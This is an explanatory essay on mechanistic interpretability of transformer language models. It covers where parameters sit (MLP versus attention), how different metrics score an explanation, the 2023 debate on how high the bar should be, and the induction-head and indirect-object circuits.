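# Why the MLP layers of language models resist interpretation, and how much of a model current methods explain

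## Where a language model keeps its parameters

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Almost all such models use the transformer architecture. Everything a transformer has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are millions to trillions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Nobody can tell what the model will do just by looking at these numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to use the weights and the activity inside the model to reconstruct the procedure it has learned, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

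A transformer alternates between attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which many papers call feed-forward networks (FFNs). Attention layers carry information from one place in the text to another, and researchers found the first mechanisms they could interpret there. Progress on the MLP layers has been much slower. These layers hold most of the weights, so any estimate of how much of a model people can explain depends heavily on them.

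### From tokens to a prediction

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use a great deal, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). It stores an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, for each token. The length of that vector is the model's width, usually written *d*.

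For what happens next, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, supplied a description that suits interpretability well. Each token position carries a vector of width *d*, the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so that at any depth the stream is just the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers before. The stream does no processing of its own; the layers communicate through it. One block of the model consists of an attention layer and then an MLP layer:

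$$x' = x + \sum_h h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

The sum runs over the attention heads *h* of the block. The smallest GPT-2 stacks 12 such blocks and GPT-3 stacks 96. After the last block, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. (The full architecture also rescales the stream before each layer, a step with too few parameters to matter here.)

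Attention heads are the only parts that let one position affect another. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and each earlier one. The match between the query and each key determines how much weight that key's position receives. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, and an output matrix projects the average into the residual stream at the current position. Each head therefore has four matrices, for queries, keys, values and output.

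An MLP layer works on each position separately. Leaving out small constant terms, its equation is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x) = \sum_i \sigma\!\left(w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot x\right) w^{\text{out}}_i$$

where σ is the activation function, which acts on one number at a time. GPT-2 uses a function called GELU, a smooth curve that stays near zero for clearly negative inputs and leaves clearly positive ones almost unchanged. The second form of the equation is the useful one for interpretation, because it splits the layer into neurons. Neuron *i* has *d* input weights and *d* output weights. It "reads" from the stream in the sense that the dot product of the stream with its input weights fixes its activation, and it "writes" by adding its output weights to the stream, multiplied by that activation. The direction in which it writes never changes, only the amount.

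Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying the output weights of a neuron in the last MLP layer by the unembedding matrix gives a list of the tokens that the neuron makes more or less likely. A neuron in an earlier layer also affects the output through the layers after it, and the list leaves out those effects.

### The weights of one block

In the standard design, the attention heads split the width *d* equally. With twelve heads and a width of 768, each head works with vectors of 64 numbers. The query matrices of all the heads together form one *d* × *d* matrix. Their key, value and output matrices likewise form one *d* × *d* matrix per type, so attention has 4*d*² weights per block. The MLP layer has 4*d* neurons. Its input and output matrices have 4*d*² entries each, or 8*d*² in total. The block therefore has 12*d*² weights, two thirds of them in the MLP.

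The formula is exact if one ignores constant terms and normalisation. For the smallest GPT-2, it gives 12 × 12 × 768², or 84,934,656. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) lists the same parameter count in its model configuration.

*Attention Is Not All You Need* (Gerber, 2025) gives a different ratio of MLP to attention parameters, 8 to 3, which would put 73% of them in the MLP. This ratio counts attention's query, key and value matrices but omits its output matrix. The paper's own table of model sizes fits the full count of 4*d*² attention parameters per block. One variant, with 24 blocks of width 1,024 and no MLP weights, has 121 million parameters. By the full count, about 101 million of these are in attention, and the other 20 million are in the embedding and unembedding matrices.

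Gerber built that variant to test whether the MLP weights are useful. He trained small models from scratch and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, on held-out text from Wikipedia. The loss was 3.001 for the standard model, which has 323 million parameters, and 3.446 without the MLP matrices. When he widened the stripped model until it had 322 million parameters again, nearly all of them now in attention, the loss was still 3.333. He trained each configuration only once, on little data, so the exact gaps aren't very reliable. But extra attention weights fairly clearly did not make up for the missing MLPs, and a second collection of texts gave the same order.

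### A four-layer example

For *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) trained a small transformer in order to decompose its weights into simpler pieces. The model has four blocks, a width of 768 and 3,072 neurons per MLP layer. The count below shows how its parameters are divided, using 768² = 589,824.

- Attention: 4 blocks × 4 × 589,824 = 9.4 million weights.
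- MLPs: 4 blocks × 8 × 589,824 = 18.9 million weights.
- Embeddings: 50,277 tokens × 768 = 38.6 million weights.

The first two lines add up to 28.3 million parameters, and the MLPs hold two thirds of them. With the embeddings included, the model has 67 million parameters, and the MLP share drops to 28%. The share would be even lower if the model used separate matrices to embed and unembed.

The familiar two thirds is the MLPs' share of the weights outside the embeddings. Papers differ on whether to count embeddings; *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that two standard references on the scaling of language models, by Kaplan and colleagues and by Hoffmann and colleagues, made opposite choices. The choice matters most in very small models, because embeddings grow in proportion to the model's width while the transformer blocks grow with its square. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) lists Pythia-14m with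 6.4 million of its 7.6 million parameters in embeddings, which leaves the MLPs with about a tenth of the total.

The four-layer model in the example has 12,288 neurons and 24 attention heads to interpret. Each neuron consists of 768 input weights and 768 output weights.

### Gated MLPs and shared keys

Current models depart from the standard block in two ways that affect the count. The first is the gated MLP, which has three matrices in place of two. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) writes it as

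$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\right]$$

where SiLU is an activation function much like GELU and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A gated neuron takes two readings of the stream, along two different directions, and its activation is the product of the two (the first after it has passed through SiLU). It still writes along a single direction. The third matrix need not make the layer larger. In Llama 2, a Meta model with gated MLPs, the number of neurons is about 2.67*d* where GPT-2 has 4*d*, and by the count in *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) both designs end up at 8*d*² per block.

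The other change is grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. This saves memory when the model generates text. If *H* query heads share *K* sets, attention's parameter count falls from 4*d*² to 2*d*²(1 + *K*/*H*). When eight query heads share each set, the count is 2.25*d*², and an MLP of unchanged size holds 78% of the block's parameters.

A current dense model (one that uses all its weights on every token) shows both changes. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The 32-billion-parameter model has 64 blocks, a width of 5,120 and 26,624 gated neurons per MLP layer. Its 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. The MLPs have 3 × 5,120 × 26,624 weights per block, or 26.17 billion across all blocks, and attention has 6.04 billion. The sum matches the published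 total of 32.21 billion outside the embeddings. The MLPs hold 81% of that total, or 75% if the embeddings are included.

Most of that shift comes from larger MLPs. Each MLP layer is 5.2 times the model's width and has three matrices, giving it 15.6*d*² weights, nearly double the standard figure. Attention has 3.6*d*², slightly less than the standard figure. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) has almost the same share of its weights in MLPs, mainly because its attention layers are small, with 32 query heads sharing only two sets of keys and values. Its MLPs have a modest 9*d*² weights per block, but they hold about 20.7 billion of the 25.2 billion weights in its language blocks, or 82%.

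### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, MLPs hold a much larger share of the parameters. The model replaces the single MLP in a block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small routing matrix picks a few of them for each token. The attention layers are unchanged. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* gives a formula for a simple version in which each block has *E* experts of 9*d*² weights each and uses one expert per token. The block holds (4 + 9*E*)*d*² weights, of which 13*d*² are used for any one token. With one expert, the MLP share is 69%. With 32 experts, MLPs make up nearly 99% of the block's stored weights, but still 69% of the weights used for each token.

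The largest K2-Horizon model also keeps most of its weights in its MLPs. It has 61 blocks and a width of 6,144. The first three blocks have ordinary gated MLPs. Each of the other 58 has 192 expert MLPs, of which 8 run on a given token, plus one expert that always runs. The experts and the three ordinary MLPs hold 370.6 of the 376.1 billion weights outside the embeddings, or 98.6%. On a single token the model uses 23.6 billion weights, of which 18.1 billion, or 77%, are in MLPs.

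The first of these two figures is typical. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 114.71 billion parameters in the larger model's MLPs and 0.96 billion in attention. The MLPs' share of the parameters used for each token varies more between models. The configuration in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) implies that the experts in Flash, the smaller model in that series, hold about 278 billion of its 284 billion parameters but only about 7.6 billion of the 13 billion it activates per token, which is less than two thirds.

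| Model | Attention | MLPs | Embeddings | MLP share without embeddings | MLP share with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer model of Braun and colleagues | 9.4M | 18.9M | 38.6M | 67% | 28% |
| K2-Horizon 32B (dense) | 6.0B | 26.2B | 2.6B | 81% | 75% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (dense, text part) | 4.4B | 20.7B | 2.7B | 82% | 74% |
| K2-Horizon 375B (experts), all weights | 5.4B | 370.6B | 3.1B | 98.6% | 97.8% |
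| K2-Horizon 375B, weights used on one token | 5.4B | 18.1B | – | 77% | – |
| gpt-oss-120b (experts), all weights | 0.96B | 114.7B | 1.2B | 99% | 98% |

### The claim of 2021

The two-thirds figure entered the debate about interpretability through Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. They had reverse engineered one- and two-layer transformers with the MLPs removed, and towards the end of their paper they considered how much of a real language model the same methods could explain. MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so a researcher who studies only attention leaves at least that much unexplained. Elhage and colleagues expected the part that could be understood without the MLPs to be smaller than the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers. For example, if a head attends to earlier positions where a particular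 MLP neuron was active, its key matrix is no easier to understand than the neuron.

The figure of one third is an upper bound based on counting matrices, since an analysis of attention alone cannot cover more weights than lie outside the MLPs. People sometimes repeat it as though researchers had explained a third of a language model. The bound also depends on the architecture. As a share of the weights outside the embeddings, it is 19% for the dense K2-Horizon model and 1.4% for the largest K2-Horizon model, or 23% of the weights that the largest model uses on a given token. Elhage and colleagues gave no percentage for how much of a large model they could explain by these methods, but wrote that it was probably "only" a "small portion".

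## What counts as explaining part of a model

The "small portion" that Elhage and colleagues described was a judgement without a number. Later papers give numbers, but these measure different things, and the same result can count as 95% by one measure and 16% by another. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe the aim of mechanistic interpretability as finding intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications of a model. An explanation therefore has to be understandable to people and match what happens inside the model. The common percentages measure only how well it matches, and some do so loosely. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, says that most studies evaluate their results ad hoc, which makes progress hard to measure.

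### Share of parameters

The most literal measure counts the weights whose role somebody has worked out and divides by all the weights:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i \in E} n_i}{N}$$

Here *E* is the set of components (heads, neurons or smaller pieces) with a tested description, $n_i$ is the number of weights in component *i*, and *N* is the total number of weights in the model, with or without embeddings. A neuron in the four-layer model of Braun and colleagues has 1,536 weights, so a hundred fully described neurons would make up about 0.5% of the weights outside the embeddings.

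Deciding what belongs in *E* is difficult. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on French text and weakly on many other things. Its role on French text may be clear while its role elsewhere is unknown, yet the formula has to include all 1,536 weights or none. Researchers who quote a percentage have usually measured how well a substitute for part of the model performs, which is easier.

### Variance explained

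The usual substitute is a dictionary, a small extra network that rebuilds an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each entry in the list is a latent. If $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector and $\bar{x}$ the average activation, the variance explained over a sample of tokens *t* is

$$V = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

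A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, pointed out that two widely used pieces of software, SAELens and SAEBench, computed something else. They took the ratio for each token first and averaged afterwards:

$$V' = 1 - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

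This version gives more weight to activations close to the average. For example, if two activations have squared distances from the average of 100 and 1, and squared reconstruction errors of 10 and 0.5, the first formula gives 90% and the second gives 70%. A third version computes the ratio separately for each coordinate of the vector and averages the results.

Heimersheim ran into this problem when he sorted the activations of Pythia-70M, a small open model, into clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. This crude method at first seemed to match all but the densest dictionaries, but he had scored it with one formula and taken the dictionaries' scores from software that used the other. After the correction, clustering explained 72 to 87% of the variance, about as much as plain dictionaries and less than the better ones. Because clustering can score this high using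 one latent at a time, without adding latents together, a high figure for variance explained is weak evidence that activations are sums of separate features.

### Loss recovered and compute recovered

Variance treats every direction in the activation alike, although the model may depend heavily on a direction that varies little. To take account of this, researchers put the reconstruction back into the running model, let the later layers work with it, and measure the loss on the next token. They compare this with the loss of the intact model and with the loss after ablation, which means removing the component or overwriting its output:

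$$R = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{rec}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for dictionaries, use this formula with the activation set to zero as the ablation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, object to that baseline. Setting the residual stream to zero wipes out everything the earlier layers computed, and the loss becomes so high that even a poor reconstruction looks good beside it. They prefer to ask how much pretraining compute a model would need to reach the same loss:

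$$K = \frac{C_{\text{rec}}}{C_0}, \qquad \text{where } L(C_{\text{rec}}) = L_{\text{rec}}$$

$C_0$ is the compute used to train the full model. *L*(*C*) is a scaling law, a curve fitted to models of the same kind, and it gives the expected loss for each amount of training compute.

An invented example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose the full model has a loss of 2.7. With one layer ablated the loss is 6.7, and with a reconstruction in the layer's place it is 2.9. The loss recovered is (6.7 − 2.9) / (6.7 − 2.7), or 95%. Now suppose that loss follows the scaling law

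$$L(C) = 1.7 + (C/C_0)^{-0.1}$$

which gives 2.7 at full compute, as it should. A loss of 2.9 requires $(C/C_0)^{-0.1} = 1.2$, so $C/C_0 = 1.2^{-10}$, which is about 0.16. The reconstruction has left a model about as good as one trained on 16% of the compute. Other values of the loss give:

| Loss with the reconstruction | Loss recovered | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2.71 | 99.75% | 91% |
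| 2.8 | 97.5% | 39% |
| 2.9 | 95% | 16% |
| 3.1 | 90% | 3.5% |
| 3.7 | 75% | 0.1% |

The measures give different scores because the early part of training removes most of the loss with little compute, and each later improvement takes more compute than the one before. Real models show a similar gap. Gao and colleagues report that one of their dictionaries for GPT-4 scores 98.2% on loss recovered and 10% on compute.

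Both measures depend on the researcher's choices. If a less damaging ablation in the invented example raised the loss only to 4.7, the same reconstruction would score 90% on loss recovered instead of 95%. Compute recovered doesn't depend on the ablation, but it is sensitive to the constants of the scaling law used to calculate it. With an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the 16% would fall to under 3%. Heimersheim also likes to express losses as compute or model size. The advantage is that most people in the field have some idea of what a model with a tenth of the training can do.

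### Circuits and causal scrubbing

Other explanations concern a single task. A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that supposedly does the work on that task. Researchers keep the circuit, ablate everything else, and compute the circuit's faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The score *m* might be the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong answer, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every component ablated. *F* can exceed 1 when components outside the circuit push the model away from the right answer. A circuit with a high *F* can also include parts it doesn't need. When *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* removed 20% of the connections from each of two published circuits, the circuits still approximated the model almost as well.

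The result depends on what replaces the ablated activations. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* compares three options: zero, the component's average activation, and its activation on another input drawn at random. Redwood argues for the random input. The claim under test is usually that a component carries no information relevant to the task, and an activation from another input doesn't depend on the current one but stays in the component's normal range. Zeros and averages can put the model in states it never otherwise enters.

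*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, builds on this idea with causal scrubbing, a general method for evaluating hypotheses quantitatively. A hypothesis has three parts: a graph of the model's computation, a second graph of the computation people believe the model performs, and a map from each node of the second graph to a node of the first.

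In a simple example, a model takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second number, and component D checks whether either condition holds. The hypothesis also treats the third number and component C as irrelevant. If this is right, A's activation on an input that starts with 5 can be replaced by its activation on one that starts with 8, because both numbers pass the check. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, swapping in a random activation wherever the hypothesis permits one. It then compares the scrubbed model's average performance with the original's. If the hypothesis is accurate, performance should barely change.

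The test catches many errors that looser methods miss, but Redwood acknowledges that some wrong hypotheses pass. It checks which inputs are equivalent for a component, but provides little evidence about what the component's value means. Vague hypotheses can also score well. The claim that the whole model computes its own output gets a perfect score because it allows no swap that would damage performance, so the score is informative only when a hypothesis is specific enough to fail.

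### Predicting from a description

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network's decisions as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. They divide the work of interpreting a network into breaking it into parts, describing the parts, and checking the descriptions.

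Dictionaries have far too many latents for people to do the checking, so a language model usually does it. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, the model is given text that activates a latent and writes a description of the latent. It then uses the description to pick out which of a set of new passages activate the latent, and its accuracy is the score.

Two finer measures separate the ways in which a description can go wrong. If *A* is the set of tokens on which the latent is active and *P* the set on which the description predicts activity, then

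$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap A|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap A|}{|A|}$$

Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that responds to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" covers every case, so it has perfect recall, but it also wrongly predicts activity on bus stops and stop signs. An earlier automated score, which depended heavily on recall, rated this description highly. Checking precision takes a lot of work because it requires searching for text where the description predicts activity but the feature is inactive.

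Even a description with good precision and recall may capture only when a unit is active. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written debate between Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and Neel Nanda, Greenblatt made this point about neurons that respond to French. A model may have many of them, and they can't all be doing the same job. He expected that if you predicted a neuron's activation from the description "French text" and subtracted the prediction from the real value, the remainder would contain much of what makes the neuron useful to the model. This suggests a stricter test that combines the two requirements, in which researchers predict the activations from the written description, put the predictions into the model, and measure the loss.

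### Good scores without an explanation

Variance explained, loss recovered and compute recovered all evaluate a substitute for the model's activations, not how many of its weights have been explained. An exact copy of an MLP layer's output would score 100% on all three without anyone having described a single weight. Conversely, someone could work out precisely what a tenth of the neurons do and find that the average loss hardly depends on them because they handle rare words. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a network's parameters and nonlinearities together implement its mechanisms, whereas a dictionary describes the activations that go in and come out.

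Shares of loss also don't add up across a model the way shares of parameters do. If two layers can do the same job, ablating either one alone raises the loss only a little, but ablating both raises it a lot. So a score of 95% for each layer, measured separately, doesn't imply 95% for the whole model. Circuit faithfulness is also measured on only one task, and the same weights may do something quite different on another.

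High fidelity is also easy to achieve if people don't have to understand the parts. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both give the example of a dictionary with infinitely many latents, only one of which is active at a time. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a separate latent for each, but it would be a lookup table that wouldn't explain how the model works. The MLP layer itself reproduces its own output perfectly, but people can't interpret its neurons. A fidelity percentage should therefore be accompanied by a measure of how well people can predict the parts' behavior, and preferably by the number of parts.

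In a comment on the 2023 debate, Lucius Bushnaq described a subtler failure, which can occur even when the parts are readable and the reconstruction is good. He imagined a network that draws animals from fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. A dictionary trained on its activations might find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant" because the requests contain giraffes and elephants. But the drawing part of the network uses only the fifty numbers, and could draw a unicorn if they were set suitably. The dictionary would have described the data rather than the variables the network uses. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that the objection applies less to language models, because they handle a huge number of different tasks but only a few at once, so there is some real sparsity to find. That seems a fair reply about sparsity in general, but interventions are still needed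 to establish that any given latent is a variable the model computes with.

### How high the bar should be

Greenblatt and Shlegeris, who co-authored causal scrubbing, argued that an explanation of a large model has to recover something like 99% of its performance, because the last few percent separate weak models from much stronger ones. Shlegeris observed that GPT-2 small is most of the way to GPT-4 when measured from a model with its components ablated, because grammar and common phrases account for so much of the loss. Greenblatt estimated that an explanation that recovered less than 98%, measured from a baseline that uses only the frequencies of words or word pairs, would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5. He called this a ballpark figure that he still had to check. If it is roughly right, an explanation that recovers 90% may cover only abilities that much weaker models share, rather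 than the abilities that worry people.

Greenblatt found published results very poor by this standard. He wrote that when researchers replaced components with their explanations, the resulting model typically performed worse than far smaller ones, even though the researchers had picked components that looked promising. His own target was to understand randomly chosen parts well enough to build a model that performs as if it had received 90% of the original training compute. In the invented example above, that would mean recovering about 99.7% of the loss.

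Nanda considered the best existing example to be an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of repeating certain earlier words. The explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text, or 30 to 40% when it also had to specify more exactly what the head attends to. Shlegeris did not consider 30 to 40% a complete explanation and thought the right standard was closer to "many nines of reliability".

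Nanda called the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but didn't accept the 99% bar. He expected models to be a pile of heuristics that interact in messy ways, so 99% might be unattainable, and he thought the gist of a mechanism could be useful without the rest. He also doubted that the missing few percent are spread evenly. GPT-4 may do better than GPT-3.5 mainly in a few crucial places, and explaining those places would then matter more than their share of the average loss suggests. He admitted that his evidence came from much smaller models.

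He also suspected that part of the shortfall comes from clumsy experiments. An ablation can change the scale of the residual stream, or remove one of two heads that normally cancel each other, which raises the loss for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Shlegeris saw no reason to assume the experiment was at fault when the explanation might be wrong. Greenblatt was willing to let researchers retrain the rest of the model around the explanation, which would help distinguish a clumsy experiment from a wrong explanation.

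Nanda suggested measuring progress over a weaker model instead, as a share of the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Shlegeris answered that this only rescales the same number. He is right mathematically, but the rescaled number is harder to misread. In the invented example, the 95% becomes 50% if the baseline is a small model with a loss of 3.1, and zero if the small model's loss is 2.9. Shlegeris proposed a similar test, which is to find a task that small models can't do and a circuit that preserves 80% of the large model's advantage on it. The participants agreed that even such a circuit would not be an explanation until somebody had said what its nodes and connections mean.

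*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* gives Greenblatt's doubts about several ways in which explanations below 99% might still be useful. One could explain only the components relevant to safety, but these are hard to understand without the others. One could also choose tasks on which GPT-4 is far ahead of GPT-3.5. If GPT-4 solved 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solved 20%, an explanation that solved 40% would impress him, but he expected it to be as hard to find as one for ordinary text. Finally, one could try to rule out dangerous behaviour without understanding most of the model, but this would work only if nothing important is in the unexplained part.

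In the comments, John Wentworth thought 99% was a reasonable working figure, but he applied it to the more modest goal of finding a small set of variables that almost completely determines some other part of the computation. Researchers could then rule out everything else before they fully understood the mechanism. Rohin Shah replied that circuit research already tries to do this, and that the difficulty is that nobody reaches 99% with a small circuit, even for pieces of behaviour.

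Much of the disagreement arises because people want explanations for different purposes. Nanda himself thought that showing a model contains no deceptive mechanism by listing all its features would require something like 99.9%. Even then, average loss is a poor guide. If a model behaves dangerously on one token in ten thousand, and the explanation adds 10 to the loss on that token alone, the average rises by 0.001, and the loss recovered in the invented example falls by only 0.025 percentage points. A researcher who wants to know why a model refused a particular request needs much less, as long as the explanation makes correct predictions. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda had given up hope of fully reverse engineering models and regarded mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many.

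## Why attention heads were read first, and how well they are understood

Elhage and colleagues left the MLP layers out of their models in 2021, explaining that they had made much more progress with attention heads than with neurons. Part of the reason is that a head is a linear function once the attention weights between positions are fixed. People can then multiply its matrices together and look up what it does to any token. They can't do this with an MLP layer because its activation function is nonlinear.

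### Two circuits in each head

Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position *j*. Leaving out a scaling constant, the output of a head at position *i* is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j\right)$$

where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ and $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$. The numbers $A_{ij}$ are the attention pattern: the share of the head's attention at position *i* that goes to position *j*. The four matrices of the head only ever act in pairs. $W_{QK}$, the query-key (QK) circuit, determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV}$, the output-value (OV) circuit, determines what it copies from there.

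Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two separately with a thought experiment. Run a model that has only attention layers and record all its attention patterns. Then run it again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, so they split into a sum of separate paths. With a single attention layer, and writing $t_j$ for the token at position *j*, $W_E$ for the embedding matrix and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix, the sum is

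$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

The first term depends only on the current token. Every other term contains a table with one row and one column per vocabulary entry, which shows how attending to one token affects the logit of another. A similar table made from $W_{QK}$ shows which tokens attend to which.

Elhage and colleagues found recognisable phrases in these tables, and also bugs. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its OV circuit has no access to the word "in" or "at". The tables are also very large. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is fully understood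 but too large for anyone to hold in mind.

An MLP neuron doesn't split up in this way. If a neuron stays inactive until its input exceeds 1.5, and two heads each contribute 1, neither head activates it alone, but together they do. No table for a single head can predict that result. GELU multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, so fixing all these factors would make the MLP linear too, but the factors would then contain much of what needs explaining. A frozen attention pattern also leaves something unexplained, but it links words that people can see, whereas a frozen factor is hard to interpret until someone finds out what its neuron does.

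### The induction head

The best-known mechanism researchers found with this approach is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. For example, after the tokens "blue chair lamp blue", the head should predict "chair". This mechanism needs two attention layers.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before and copies what it finds. The stream at "chair" now also contains the information that "blue" came before it, and the stream at "lamp" contains the same about "chair".
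2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, the second "blue". It forms its keys from the copied information about previous tokens. The key at "chair" therefore matches the query.
3. The head attends to "chair", and its OV circuit raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The match comes from one term in the attention score:

$$x_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$$

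Here $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ is the OV matrix of the previous-token head, and *x* stands for token embeddings. The term is large when the tokens at positions *i* and *j* − 1 are the same. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output feeds into another's keys. When the current token has not appeared before, the induction head attends to the start of the text and has almost no effect.

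They tested the explanation on random tokens repeated three times, where the ordinary statistics of language are no help, and the heads still attended to the right places. The weights were also consistent with the explanation, since the matching and copying matrices of all the induction heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, as one would expect of matrices that map a token to itself. A later correction to the paper complicated the explanation slightly. A software bug had hidden some connections between heads, and two of the induction heads draw on both the previous-token head and a head that attends to several recent tokens.

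Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, made the much broader claim that induction heads might produce most in-context learning, meaning that a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text. They studied 34 transformers during training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed early in training, just when in-context learning suddenly improved. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the sudden improvement shifted to that time too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

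Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational in large models. The weights of large models with MLPs are also much harder to analyse, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

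*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) supplied some of the missing causal evidence. Its experiments removed the top 1% and 3% of heads by prefix-matching score from widely used models, and it concludes that these heads are essential for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, a narrower ability than the one Olsson and colleagues measured. A high prefix-matching score also doesn't prove that a head's purpose is to copy. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), prefix matching weakened but did not disappear in models whose training did not directly reward copying from the context. Even in a randomly initialised model, adding information about previous tokens raised the highest prefix-matching score from 0.076 to 0.122.

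### The indirect-object circuit

The most famous larger circuit is in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where it should predict "Mary", the indirect object. They found 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that are mainly responsible for this prediction.

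At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. At the end of the sentence, heads that Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads pick up this information and change the queries of the name-mover heads, which makes the name movers attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. For all three name movers, the copied name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

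Wang and colleagues found the heads by path patching. They replaced a head's activation with the one it produced on the same sentence with three unrelated names. They let the change spread only along chosen routes and measured the gap between the logits of the two original names. Unexpectedly, two heads consistently lowered the logit of the right name. Others, the backup name movers, began to copy the name only after the researchers ablated the regular name movers, so removing a component can change the mechanism under study.

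The circuit covers very little of what GPT-2 small does. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, in which each name, place and object was a single token. The model preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a testbed, reports 79.7% accuracy in its own run. Even within the templates, the circuit failed the most demanding of Wang and colleagues' tests.

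The circuit also depends on MLP layers. Wang and colleagues never altered the MLPs in their main experiments, and path patching lets effects travel through them. In a preliminary check, the model could still do the task when any single MLP layer other than the first was removed, but not when all the later ones were removed together. The researchers left the role of the MLPs to future work, so the 26 heads explain how information moves between the names but not what the MLPs contribute.

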